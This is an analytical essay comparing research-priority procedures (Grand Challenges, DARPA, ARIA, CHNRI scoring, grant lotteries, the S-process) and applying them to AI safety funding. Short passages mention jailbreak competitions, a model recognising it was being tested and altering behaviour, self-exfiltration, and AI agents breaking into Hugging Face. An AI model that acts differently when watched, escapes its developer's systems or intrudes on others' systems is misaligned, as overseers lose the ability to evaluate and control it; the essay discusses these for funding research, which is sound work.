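| Create new vaccines | Reliable laboratory tests for weakened live vaccines; better design of antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system recognises; knowledge of which immune responses protect people |
| Control insects that spread disease | A genetic method; a chemical method |
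| Improve nutrition | One staple crop with a full range of nutrients |
| Limit drug resistance | Drugs and delivery systems that make resistance less likely |
| Cure lasting infections | Therapies for latent infections; immunological cures for chronic infections |
| Measure health in poor countries | Ways to assess a whole population; tests for several conditions at the point of care |

### What the definition left out

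Varmus and his co-organisers acknowledged that their definition excluded exploratory research, because proposers had to describe a path past a known obstacle. They also acknowledged that breakthroughs usually grow out of such research. They ruled out field-building too, such as training scientists or opening laboratories in poor countries, which they considered important but outside the programme's purpose.

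The list leans heavily towards infectious disease. The organisers said this was because infections account for the widest gaps in health between rich and poor countries, and because their causes are well known, which makes it easier to say what stands in the way of a cure. For example, a vaccine researcher can explain why a measles vaccine spoils in the heat, but a depression researcher could name the obstacle to a cure much less confidently, even though a cure would help many people.

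Jordan also recorded what board members hoped for at the start of the meeting. Anthony Fauci wanted a cure for latent infections, Florence Wambugu wanted something on malnutrition, and Odile Puijalon wanted accurate diagnosis, and all three subjects made the list. Gustav Nossal asked for at least one challenge on non-communicable disease and did not get it. Julio Frenk, Gerald Keusch and Nirmal Ganguly all stressed behaviour or the social sciences, but none of the 14 challenges is about either. The board thought clean water was very important, but nobody had offered a convincing challenge on it, so the board left water and non-communicable disease for later workshops.

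We would expect this pattern from the definition. It could also reflect the board's membership, since many members specialised in infectious disease, and a group that decides by talking can follow its most persuasive speakers. Either way, a place on the list showed that scientists understood a problem well enough to describe a way forward, not that it was more important than the problems the board left off.

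### What became of the projects

Scientists responded to the 14 challenges with more than 1,500 project ideas, and the funders chose 43, about 3%. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a background paper from June 2005, lists $450 million from the foundation, $27.1 million from Wellcome and $4.5 million from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. The total is about $480 million, or about $11 million per project. The projects involved collaborators in 33 countries. Researchers would receive the full amount of some grants only if they met interim milestones.

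The challenge to make vaccines that need no refrigeration shows that a well-defined problem can still be the wrong one to solve. The foundation expected 151 million doses to spoil in developing countries in 2005 because of poor refrigeration. It funded three teams. Abraham Sonenshein of Tufts University received $5 million to put vaccines inside heat-resistant bacterial spores, the company TransForm received $8.8 million to search for stable formulations, and another company, RxKinetix, received $789,000 to test protective polymers.

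Sonenshein got tetanus proteins into a spore that survives heat and cold, but his grant ended before he could add the diphtheria and whooping cough vaccines or start trials in people, according to the Deccan Herald's account of the foundation's five-year review. Several other techniques worked too. By then, though, donors had put billions of dollars into distributing a dozen refrigerated vaccines, including hundreds of millions from the Gates Foundation. The need for refrigeration was a real obstacle, but removing it for one vaccine at a time helps little when a clinic still needs a refrigerator for ten others. The board had asked whether poor countries could use each result, and it still chose this challenge.

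At the review, Gates estimated that up to two-thirds of the grants had not been renewed or might not be. Some of these projects had run into scientific or political trouble. Others had not failed, but another group had found a better approach or the foundation had changed its goal. Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist at Emory University, lost his grant because drug companies and the NIH were all offering him money. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore had planned to reprogram patients' stem cells to make antibodies against HIV. This proved too difficult, so the foundation redirected his grant to a simpler approach using muscle cells.

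Gates had expected several heat-stable vaccines by 2010, but at the review he said he would be surprised to see even one by 2015. In 2014, at the programme's tenth anniversary, he used the word "naive" four times to describe himself and the foundation, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’*. By then the foundation had spent $1 billion on all its Grand Challenges programmes, and none of the projects had contributed significantly to saving lives. Gates said he had underestimated both the science and the work of introducing a new product where people lack clean water and basic medical care.

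Even so, the foundation estimated that 20% of the original projects were on track to have a real-world impact, about as many as Gates said he had expected. If nine of the 43 succeed, the funders will have paid roughly $54 million for each success, which could be good value for a product that saves many lives. One of Gates's favourite projects grew out of a $7 million grant to Scott O'Neill, an Australian biologist who infects mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* bacteria. O'Neill first hoped the bacteria would kill mosquitoes before they grew old, but the project later used bacteria that block the transmission of dengue. A randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found that releasing these mosquitoes reduced dengue by 77%, but the result was published in 2021, too late to inform anyone judging the programme in 2014.

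The 20% was the funder's own estimate. Varmus, who had chaired the original board, used the anniversary to ask for a critical evaluation, saying that nobody knew whether the programme had succeeded. *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016) introduced the foundation's detailed studies of 14 of the 44 first-round grants (the foundation's counts of the projects vary slightly). The studies describe how research for poor countries unfolds, but they cannot establish a success rate because they leave out the other 30 grants.

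David McCoy, a public health expert in London, told HeraldNet that the programme's main harm was the opportunity cost of constantly looking for new solutions when health systems could not deliver the existing ones. His view fits the abandoned refrigeration projects but not the dengue result. To settle the argument, someone would have to estimate what $480 million would have achieved if spent on clinics.

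Some of the foundation's later claims of success concern field-building, which the original definition excluded, so no applicant in 2003 could have asked for it. Steven Buchsbaum, a deputy director there, wrote in *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation* (2018) that the network of partner programmes and the money it brought might matter more than the innovations. By then the network had funded more than 2,200 projects. Gates also counted the arrival of talented scientists in global health as a clear success. This field-building may have been valuable, but the number of projects funded measures activity, and the 2018 essay includes no estimate of the health gained.

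### Three other procedures

Other funders give the first move to a single manager, to patients and clinicians, or to a committee of experts.

| Procedure | Who proposes problems | Who decides | What drops out | Is the result ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenges | Anyone who answers an open call | A board, by oral consensus | Problems without a known obstacle | No |
| DARPA and ARIA | A programme manager | The agency approves the programme; the manager directs it | Problems that no manager takes up | No |
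| James Lind Alliance | Patients, carers and clinicians | The same groups, by vote and then discussion | Questions that research has already answered | Yes, a top ten |
| Singapore Consensus | A committee that draws on published agendas | The committee, after several rounds of comments | Policy research and narrow AI systems | No |

At DARPA, a programme manager has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran the agency in the 1970s. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks the manager to explain the aim without jargon, and to say how people pursue it today and what is new about the approach. It also asks who would benefit, what the risks are, what the work would cost, how long it would take, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show success. A DARPA official told British MPs, in testimony recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the manager opens a competition for teams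 once the agency approves the programme.

A manager who proposed heat-stable vaccines would have had to explain what difference success would make and how vaccines reach villages today, which in an honest answer would have included refrigerators. But an enthusiast can give a hopeful answer to any of the eight questions, so how well the questions work depends largely on who reads the answers. Buchsbaum, who worked at DARPA before he joined the Gates Foundation, told The Learning Agency that the list was a "useful conversation starter" and not a doctrine.

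ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, asked its first programme directors to begin one step earlier, by choosing an area likely to produce breakthroughs, which it calls an "opportunity space". The area must be important if the idea behind it is true, under-explored relative to its potential, and ripe for new people or money to make a difference (ARIA, 2023). These tests are close to importance, neglectedness and tractability. For example, the case for better robot bodies was that an ageing world will lack workers for physical jobs, that engineers had improved robots' brains more than their bodies, and that new materials had made new designs possible.

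In ARIA's process, the director then collects comments from researchers, publishes a thesis that sets out the programme's aims, and calls for proposals. Experts review the programme against fixed criteria, but the director keeps creative control, according to ARIA's *Looking beyond what exists today to the breakthroughs we’ll need tomorrow*. Under the UK government's policy for the agency, the director picks the projects and makes sure that they form a coherent whole. Because one person makes these choices, a programme can back an idea that a 20-member board would never agree on, but it can also spend several years on that person's mistake.

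In 2026 ARIA limited this freedom by fixing seven opportunity spaces in advance. Its chief executive explains in *Opportunity spaces* that it did so because directors working on different subjects kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems. New directors no longer spend their first months choosing an area. A candidate whose best idea lies outside the seven spaces probably has a harder case to make than before.

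The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative founded in 2004, starts with people who live with an illness or treat it. Its purpose, according to the James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, is to tell research funders what matters to those who will use the results. The James Lind Alliance's *How does a JLA PSP work?* gives the steps:

1. A steering group with equal representation of patients, carers and clinicians agrees a plan.
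2. A survey asks all three groups which questions they want research to answer, and staff also search the literature for gaps.
3. An information specialist helps to combine the responses into summary questions.
4. The partnership checks these against existing evidence and removes those that research has answered.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians vote to shorten the list.
6. A workshop discusses the 25 to 30 highest-ranked questions and agrees a top ten.

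A partnership on leg surgery for children took 18 months to produce a list of ten research questions. It collected 1,023 questions from 388 people and judged 801 of them to be genuine uncertainties. It condensed these to 75, then to 26 for a workshop. The 33 people at the workshop, including three patients and nine parents or carers, chose the ten.

This gives a funder an order of priority, which the Grand Challenges board did not. It also removes questions that someone has already answered, a check that would benefit most fields. But none of the steps includes an estimate of what a study would cost or whether it could succeed. Patients are also unlikely to suggest basic research, such as finding out which immune responses protect people, because they experience the disease and its treatment rather than the underlying biology. Choosing the questions also doesn't guarantee that funders will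 pay to study them.

A similar partnership could work for harms that AI systems already cause. Parents and doctors could say what they want to know about chatbots and teenagers' mental health. Nobody has lived through the loss of control over an advanced AI system, so a survey about that risk would collect fears and expert forecasts rather than experience.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, the product of two conferences, is the nearest thing AI safety has to an international list of research problems. A planning committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, wrote the first draft in 2025. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on agendas from companies, academics and government institutes. More than 100 people from 11 countries met that April to discuss the draft, and the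 committee revised it several times in response to comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) groups the problems into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

A larger committee repeated the exercise in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, society's resilience when prevention fails, because incidents of misuse had multiplied. The main report now has 21 sections on particular kinds of research, from secure testing to the behaviour of groups of AI agents.

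The organisers reported strong agreement on priorities but acknowledged that contributors did not all agree on how to order them. People can easily agree that 21 kinds of research all matter, because nobody has to give anything up. The 2026 summary singles out misuse, the safety of openly released models, and systems that resist oversight as subjects that recent events have made critical. Each covers a great deal of research, and the organisers did not rank the three. A funder with $10 million and 21 candidates would still have to make its own choice, perhaps with the kind of vote that the James Lind Alliance uses or with numerical scores.

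The 2026 edition is blunt in places, although it has to satisfy competing companies and countries. For example, it warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Its narrow scope is a more serious problem than timidity, because both editions cover technical research and leave out research on AI policy. Yet Bengio and colleagues conclude that a lack of scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck, since companies could have prevented some of the past year's incidents with methods they already had.

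### Which AI safety problems have a known obstacle

A funder can apply the 2003 definition of a grand challenge to AI safety by asking whether anyone can name the obstacle in each problem and describe a way to overcome it. The 2026 consensus provides much of the evidence, because it describes recent progress and remaining difficulties for nearly every kind of research it covers.

Protecting *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, comes close to meeting the definition. A user can train such a model a little further and restore dangerous abilities that its developer had suppressed. Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of this retraining. Keeping dangerous text out of the training data from the start is more promising. In one experiment, a model trained without text on biological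 hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected after training.

A funder could turn this into a challenge to train a model that is as useful as its rivals for ordinary biology and withstands, say, 100,000 steps of hostile retraining. Nobody yet knows which abilities the filtering works for or how to do it cheaply on a very large dataset, but researchers can work on both questions now and can tell when they have made progress.

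Secure testing by outsiders also meets the definition. Evaluators need deep access to a company's model but don't want the company to see the tests in advance, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. Researchers know that systems protecting both sides are possible. The remaining work is to decide how much access each kind of test requires and to build the systems. This is mainly engineering, so a contract would be more useful than a call for unexpected ideas.

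Jailbreaks are a clear obstacle, but it is unclear how to prevent them. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Developers train their models on known attacks, which makes new attacks much harder to find but does not stop them. A funder could still set a target for how much effort a successful attack should take, just as the 2003 board asked for drugs that make resistance less likely rather than for an end to resistance.

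A harder case is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. When Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers can remove clues that give a test away, but a more capable model may notice clues they missed. Any challenge would therefore have to specify which models a test should fool, and a solution might fail on the next model released.

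Other parts of the field don't yet fit the definition at all:

- **Giving a model the goals its developers intend.** Scientists largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most alignment research works on behaviour instead. Nobody can say what removing the obstacle would look like.
- **Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.** Researchers have ideas, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, but these may fail with systems far beyond human ability. Where AI systems do the supervising, nobody has verified that those systems are themselves aligned.
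- **Interpretability.** Its main aim for safety is still to find out whether studying a model's insides offers practical advantages over simpler methods. That is exploratory research.
- **Disagreement about how AI should behave.** Bengio and colleagues call this fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures can make a compromise acceptable.

A funder that copied the Grand Challenges would therefore fund open-weight models and secure testing and offer little for alignment in the fuller sense, much as the 2003 board chose vaccines and left out non-communicable disease. That might be right if the better-understood problems were also the most dangerous, but the procedure would give the funder no way to check whether they were.

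For some AI harms, a technical challenge would repeat the mistake of the heat-stable vaccines. The science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse is comparatively mature, and the main constraints are the lack of common standards, adoption by companies and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Adoption is also the largest barrier to labelling AI-generated content, and a better detector would help little if platform companies did not install it. It may be more useful for researchers to study why companies leave known safeguards unused, a question the 2026 consensus includes.

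Exploratory work needs a different kind of call for proposals. The last Heilmeier question, which asks what exams will check for success, is useful here because an exam can test whether an approach is worth pursuing even when nobody can describe the whole path to a solution. For interpretability, a funder could plant a fault in a model and see whether teams with the new tools find it more often than teams without them. If the teams with the tools do no better after several rounds, the funder will have a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

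## Scoring the problems and turning scores into budgets

The Grand Challenges board chose 14 problems and the Singapore Consensus describes 21 kinds of research, but neither list is ranked or includes a budget for each item. Many groups in global health rank candidates by asking experts to score each one. Their most common method comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which developed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding.

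Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led that work. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) cites two reviews that found the method had become the dominant approach in the published literature. Rudan and his collaborators also wrote much of the literature on how well it works, so there is little independent evidence.

### The CHNRI method step by step

*Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (Rudan, Gibson and colleagues, 2008) contains the full instructions. A small team representing the funder runs the exercise. The team first establishes the context: whose health the research should improve, how much illness and death the problem causes, how soon results should arrive, whose values count, and how much risk the funder will take.

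The team next picks its criteria. Five are standard, and they roughly follow the path from a study to a health benefit:

- **Answerability:** could a study answer the question?
- **Effectiveness:** would the resulting treatment or programme work?
- **Deliverability:** could the people who need it get it, at a price someone can pay?
- **Burden reduction:** how much of the disease could it remove at best?
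- **Equity:** would it help disadvantaged people most?

The team then brings in experts, who write three yes-or-no questions for each criterion. For burden reduction, the guidelines' sample questions are whether success could remove at least 5%, 10% and 15% of the disease burden. Research that could remove 16% and research that could remove 60% therefore both get full marks.

Next the experts list the options, each about the size of a three-to-five-year research programme. Rudan sorts them into description (measuring a problem and its causes), delivery (making better use of existing treatments), development (improving those treatments) and discovery (finding new ones). For measles, these might be counting cases, getting vaccine to remote villages, making a vaccine that survives heat, and inventing a new kind of vaccine. This makes the experts less likely to overlook delivery research, which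 few scientists find glamorous.

The experts then score the options separately. They enter 1 for yes, 0 for no, and 0.5 if they know the subject but can't decide, and they leave a question blank if they don't know enough to answer it. Then:

- criterion score = sum of the answers ÷ number of answers given × 100

In one of the guidelines' examples, three experts could have given nine answers. They gave seven, which added up to 3.5, so the option scored 50 (3.5 divided by 7, as a percentage). Rudan and colleagues call this score a measure of collective optimism. It is a share of yes votes, so a 50 doesn't mean the option has a 50% chance of success.

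People outside the expert group, such as patients, officials or donors, come in at the next stage. They don't score the options, because most of them lack the technical knowledge. They score the criteria instead, by dividing an imaginary $100 among the five. They can also set a threshold for each criterion, and the team removes any option that falls below one. The final score is a weighted average:

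- priority score = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W₅S₅) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₅)

Each S is a criterion score, and each W is the average amount of money people gave to that criterion. If nobody has set weights, the priority score is the plain average of the criterion scores.

As a hypothetical example, a funder might compare developing a measles vaccine that survives heat with studying how to get the existing vaccine to remote villages.

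| Criterion | Heat-stable vaccine | Delivery study | Equal weights | Weights that favour quick results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 60 | 90 | $20 | $30 |
| Effectiveness | 80 | 70 | $20 | $15 |
| Deliverability | 50 | 80 | $20 | $30 |
| Burden reduction | 90 | 40 | $20 | $15 |
| Equity | 70 | 60 | $20 | $10 |
| **Priority score, vaccine** | | | **70** | **65.5** |
| **Priority score, delivery study** | | | **68** | **73.5** |

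With equal weights, the vaccine scores two points higher than the delivery study. When people give more weight to answerability and deliverability, the delivery study scores eight points higher, even though the experts' answers haven't changed.

Averaging also lets high scores on some criteria make up for a fatal weakness on another. A treatment that scored 100 on four criteria and 0 on deliverability would average 80, though nobody would receive it. Thresholds exist to prevent this. A threshold of 60 on deliverability would remove the heat-stable vaccine before anyone calculated its priority score.

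The guidelines also ask for a measure of how far the scorers agree, called kappa:

- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts give the same answer to 80% of the questions, and each says yes 80% of the time. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A funder can use a low kappa to find the options that most need discussion.

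The weakest step is turning scores into budgets. For a funder that already has a portfolio, Rudan and colleagues recommend choosing the set of options with the highest total score that fits the budget. But the scores aren't measured in units of benefit. With $10 million, a funder following this rule would choose ten $1 million studies that score 40 each, for a total of 400, over one $10 million trial that scores 90, even if the trial would save far more lives. An applicant could also double a project's contribution to the total by splitting it in two. The scores are more useful for deciding what to look at first than for setting budgets.

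### What users change, and whose weights they use

Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 published CHNRI exercises in a later paper in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. On average, 48 people scored 86 ideas. The organisers changed the standard criteria in 34 of the 50 exercises. The number of criteria ranged from three to 13, and the most common additions were feasibility, acceptability, low cost and sustainability.

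The review presents this as flexibility, which is fair because dementia research in Europe and newborn care in Bangladesh raise different questions. But it also lets the people who run an exercise skew the result before any expert has answered a question, and a score of 80 in one exercise can't be compared with an 80 in another.

The deadline in the context matters as much as the criteria. In 37 of the exercises the organisers wanted an effect on health within ten years, and in another ten exercises they wanted it sooner. Delivery research often came top. Basic research did well only where the organisers allowed more than ten years and hardly any treatments existed. Rudan and colleagues think longer deadlines would have moved the rankings towards development and discovery, so a funder that asks for quick results is partly deciding which kinds of research rank highest.

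Most organisers left out the stakeholder step. Only 13 of the 50 exercises involved anyone beyond the funders, researchers and technical experts, and almost half of those 13 borrowed weights from a single earlier study. Part of that study was a questionnaire that 20 people filled in at a conference.

To get a broader set of weights, Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues paid 1,051 people in 73 countries to rate 15 criteria from 0 to 5 (*Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, 2019). Ratings differed significantly between regions on 13 of the criteria, and between people with and without a health background on 11. For example, the average rating for low cost was 4.28 in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.57 in North America. But only 32 respondents lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and the sample as a whole was young and two-thirds male.

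These differences are real but mostly too small to matter for the five standard criteria. Dividing $100 among the five in proportion to their average ratings gives each between $19.75 and $20.21. Even the South Asian respondents, who cared least about disease burden of any large group, would give it $19.55. None of these weights would reverse the ranking in the measles example.

The format of the questions may explain this. People who rate criteria one at a time don't have to choose between them, as with the Singapore Consensus. A funder that wants to know whether its stakeholders disagree should make them divide the $100.

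### The 2025 survey of AI safety priorities

The closest equivalent in AI safety is a survey that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, helped run between December 2024 and March 2025. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, of whom 53 did.

For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Then:

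- promise = average importance × average tractability

This is close to the formula for dividing money between fields. Because the survey asks what a fixed sum would achieve on top of current spending, its tractability rating already covers much of what that formula splits into tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying also penalizes a fatal weakness more than the CHNRI average does. However, the ratings measure how strongly people agree with a statement, so they compress large differences. An expert who thinks one area would do a hundred times as much good as another can rate them no further apart than 5 and 1.

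The table shows the six highest-ranked areas. The last column shows what promise would be if one rater had given one point less for importance.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | With one point less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what abilities larger models will develop | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 19.83 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 18.78 |
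| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 19.13 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 19.23 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 18.06 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 18.33 |

Weapons tests rank second, but only three people rated them. If one of the three had ticked "agree" instead of "strongly agree" for importance, the area would have scored 18.78 and dropped below the other four in the published top five. The same change would have lowered the score for the search for hidden abilities, which 16 people rated, by only a quarter of a point.

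Different people also rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited many of the respondents because they had written a leading paper in one of the areas, and asked them to rate only subjects they knew. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but an area with enthusiastic specialists can outrank one whose specialists are more candid about its difficulties. In a CHNRI exercise, the same experts are supposed to score the whole list, so a generous scorer raises every option's score.

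Twenty-nine of the 105 areas had too few ratings to rank, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so their absence from the ranking is not evidence about their value. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and one rater could not have produced that pattern. A funder could reasonably conclude that specialists want more money for testing, but not that forecasting AI abilities deserves more money than monitoring AI agents.

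### What a two-year definition does to long projects

Suppose a programme to protect data centres from foreign spies would cost $50 million, take five years and produce nothing usable before the end. An honest expert would disagree that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress, so the programme would get a low score for tractability, even if the finished programme would do ten times as much good per dollar as a new set of tests.

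O'Brien and colleagues were aware of this, and they drew attention to eight areas that respondents considered important but not tractable on that scale:

| Area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Restricting who can reach a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity | Preventing tampering with the hardware and software that a model depends on | 4.57 | 3.00 |
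| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Finding out how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Weight security and key management | Protecting the numbers that make up a model from theft | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | Running models in isolation, shielded from the rest of the machine | 4.57 | 3.43 |
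| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Finding out whether someone has tampered with a model or its training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers | 4.25 | 3.25 |

A ninth area in their table, a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, has a much smaller gap between the two ratings. "Not tractable" is a strong phrase for most of these results, since a 3 on this scale is neutral. Understanding how models reason even appears among the 15 most promising areas, because its perfect score for importance offset its 3.5 for tractability.

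Six of the eight areas are security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund such work through coordinated programmes of more than $10 million lasting two to five years. Respondents answered more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they might rate some of these areas higher now. Even so, the low tractability scores do not show that the work is a poor use of money. To find out, a funder could ask the same experts what $100 million would achieve in five years.

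### How far expert reviewers agree

Most of the evidence comes from the NIH's review panels, and it suggests that experts do not agree closely. Three raters may therefore be too few.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. An application's result depended more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed, partly because reviewers had no common scale. Members of the team told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

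Discussion made the members of a panel agree more with one another, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers before they met and 0.67 within panels after discussion. Between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A funder that watched only one panel might have trusted its consensus.

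One objection to this study is that the NIH had eventually funded every proposal, some after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. The reviewers were therefore separating good applications from very good ones. A later experiment partly addressed this objection by giving 412 scientists 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had not funded, and agreement was still low.

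Raters seem to agree more closely in European evidence, but perhaps not closely enough for funding decisions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals to a large EU scheme, each scored out of 100 by three people. A rater's score was typically about five points from the average. Whether that is close enough depends on how tightly the proposals' scores bunch together. If hundreds of proposals score between 85 and 95, five points can decide which ones get funded.

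Reviewers seem to agree much more often on weak applications than on strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers on whether an application deserved money. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Choosing reviewers more carefully may not increase agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it tested, including expertise and experience, had small effects on disagreement.

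### Whether their scores predict anything

Reviewers who disagree can still be useful if their average score helps predict how a project will turn out. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) tested this on more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even among scientists with similar records at similar institutions. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

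That is modest but real predictive power. Researchers disagree about where in the ranking it lies. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the data that had ranked in the top 20% of applications. Within that group, scores did little to separate more productive grants from less productive ones. If someone had picked one of each at random, the more productive grant would have had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. What little predictive power the scores had came from the top 2%. The NIH usually stops funding somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, so its panels put much of their effort into ranking applications that their scores cannot reliably separate.

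Neither analysis can show how well reviewers choose overall, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who worked at NIH, give two reasons why the scores may be more informative than they look. NIH institutes don't pick at random when they fund an application with a slightly worse score, so they may be choosing ones with strengths that the score missed. They also negotiate improvements with applicants before funding them, so the project that produced the papers may be better than the one the panel scored.

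### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder loses little by choosing among the good ones at random. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommended this approach, called a partial lottery, with reviewers removing the weaker proposals first. Suppose a funder has 200 applications and money for 30. If its reviewers reject 120 and agree that five are outstanding, it funds those five and draws the other 25 from the remaining 75, giving each a one-in-three chance.

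Several funders already draw lots to choose among some applications. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates how uncertain each application's rank is, and can draw lots among applications too close to the cut-off to separate. The British Academy introduced a draw for its small research grants in 2022 and has since reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners. That is encouraging, but publicity for the new scheme could also explain it.

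In a survey published in 2020, 63% of the 126 New Zealand applicants who replied accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant, and past winners supported lotteries more than unsuccessful applicants did. Most said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The lottery seems to save applicants less work than its supporters hoped, although it may save reviewers some.

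None of these results shows whether lotteries lead to better research, but lotteries could help funders measure what their money achieves. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck, so a funder could estimate the effect of its grants by following both groups for ten years. Li and Agha could not measure this effect because panels had chosen the grants they studied.

In AI safety, a draw would need a stricter first stage than in most fields, because some projects could do harm as well as waste money. One respondent to O'Brien's survey worried that work on forecasting models' abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more capable models. Reviewers would have to remove projects that could do harm before the draw, and they may disagree about which ones those are.

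### The S-process

Rankings and lotteries don't determine how large each grant should be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work on AI risk, chooses projects and grant sizes together, using what it calls the S-process (S for simulation). Its evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. A computer program then allocates the budget in small steps, each time to the grant where the next dollar would do the most good.

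Take one evaluator and two invented applicants. A laboratory wants to test a new way of monitoring AI agents, and its first dollar is worth 10 points. The value falls steadily to zero at $1 million, because the laboratory could not use more. A training programme for new researchers starts at 6 points and reaches zero only at $3 million. With grants measured in units of $100,000:

- value of the laboratory's next dollar = 10 − a
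- value of the training programme's next dollar = 6 − 0.2b

The laboratory gets all the money until its grant reaches $400,000, when its next dollar is also worth 6. From then on, the program divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same to both recipients. With a budget of $1 million, a + b = 10 and 10 − a = 6 − 0.2b, so a and b are both 5.

| Budget | Laboratory | Training programme | Value of the last dollar |
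|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | 5 |
| $1.6 million | $600,000 | $1 million | 4 |

A funder that ranked the two applicants only by the value of their first dollar would have given the whole $1 million to the laboratory. Splitting the money does 30% more good, by the evaluator's own figures. With a budget of $1.6 million, the applicant whose first dollar was worth less gets the larger grant.

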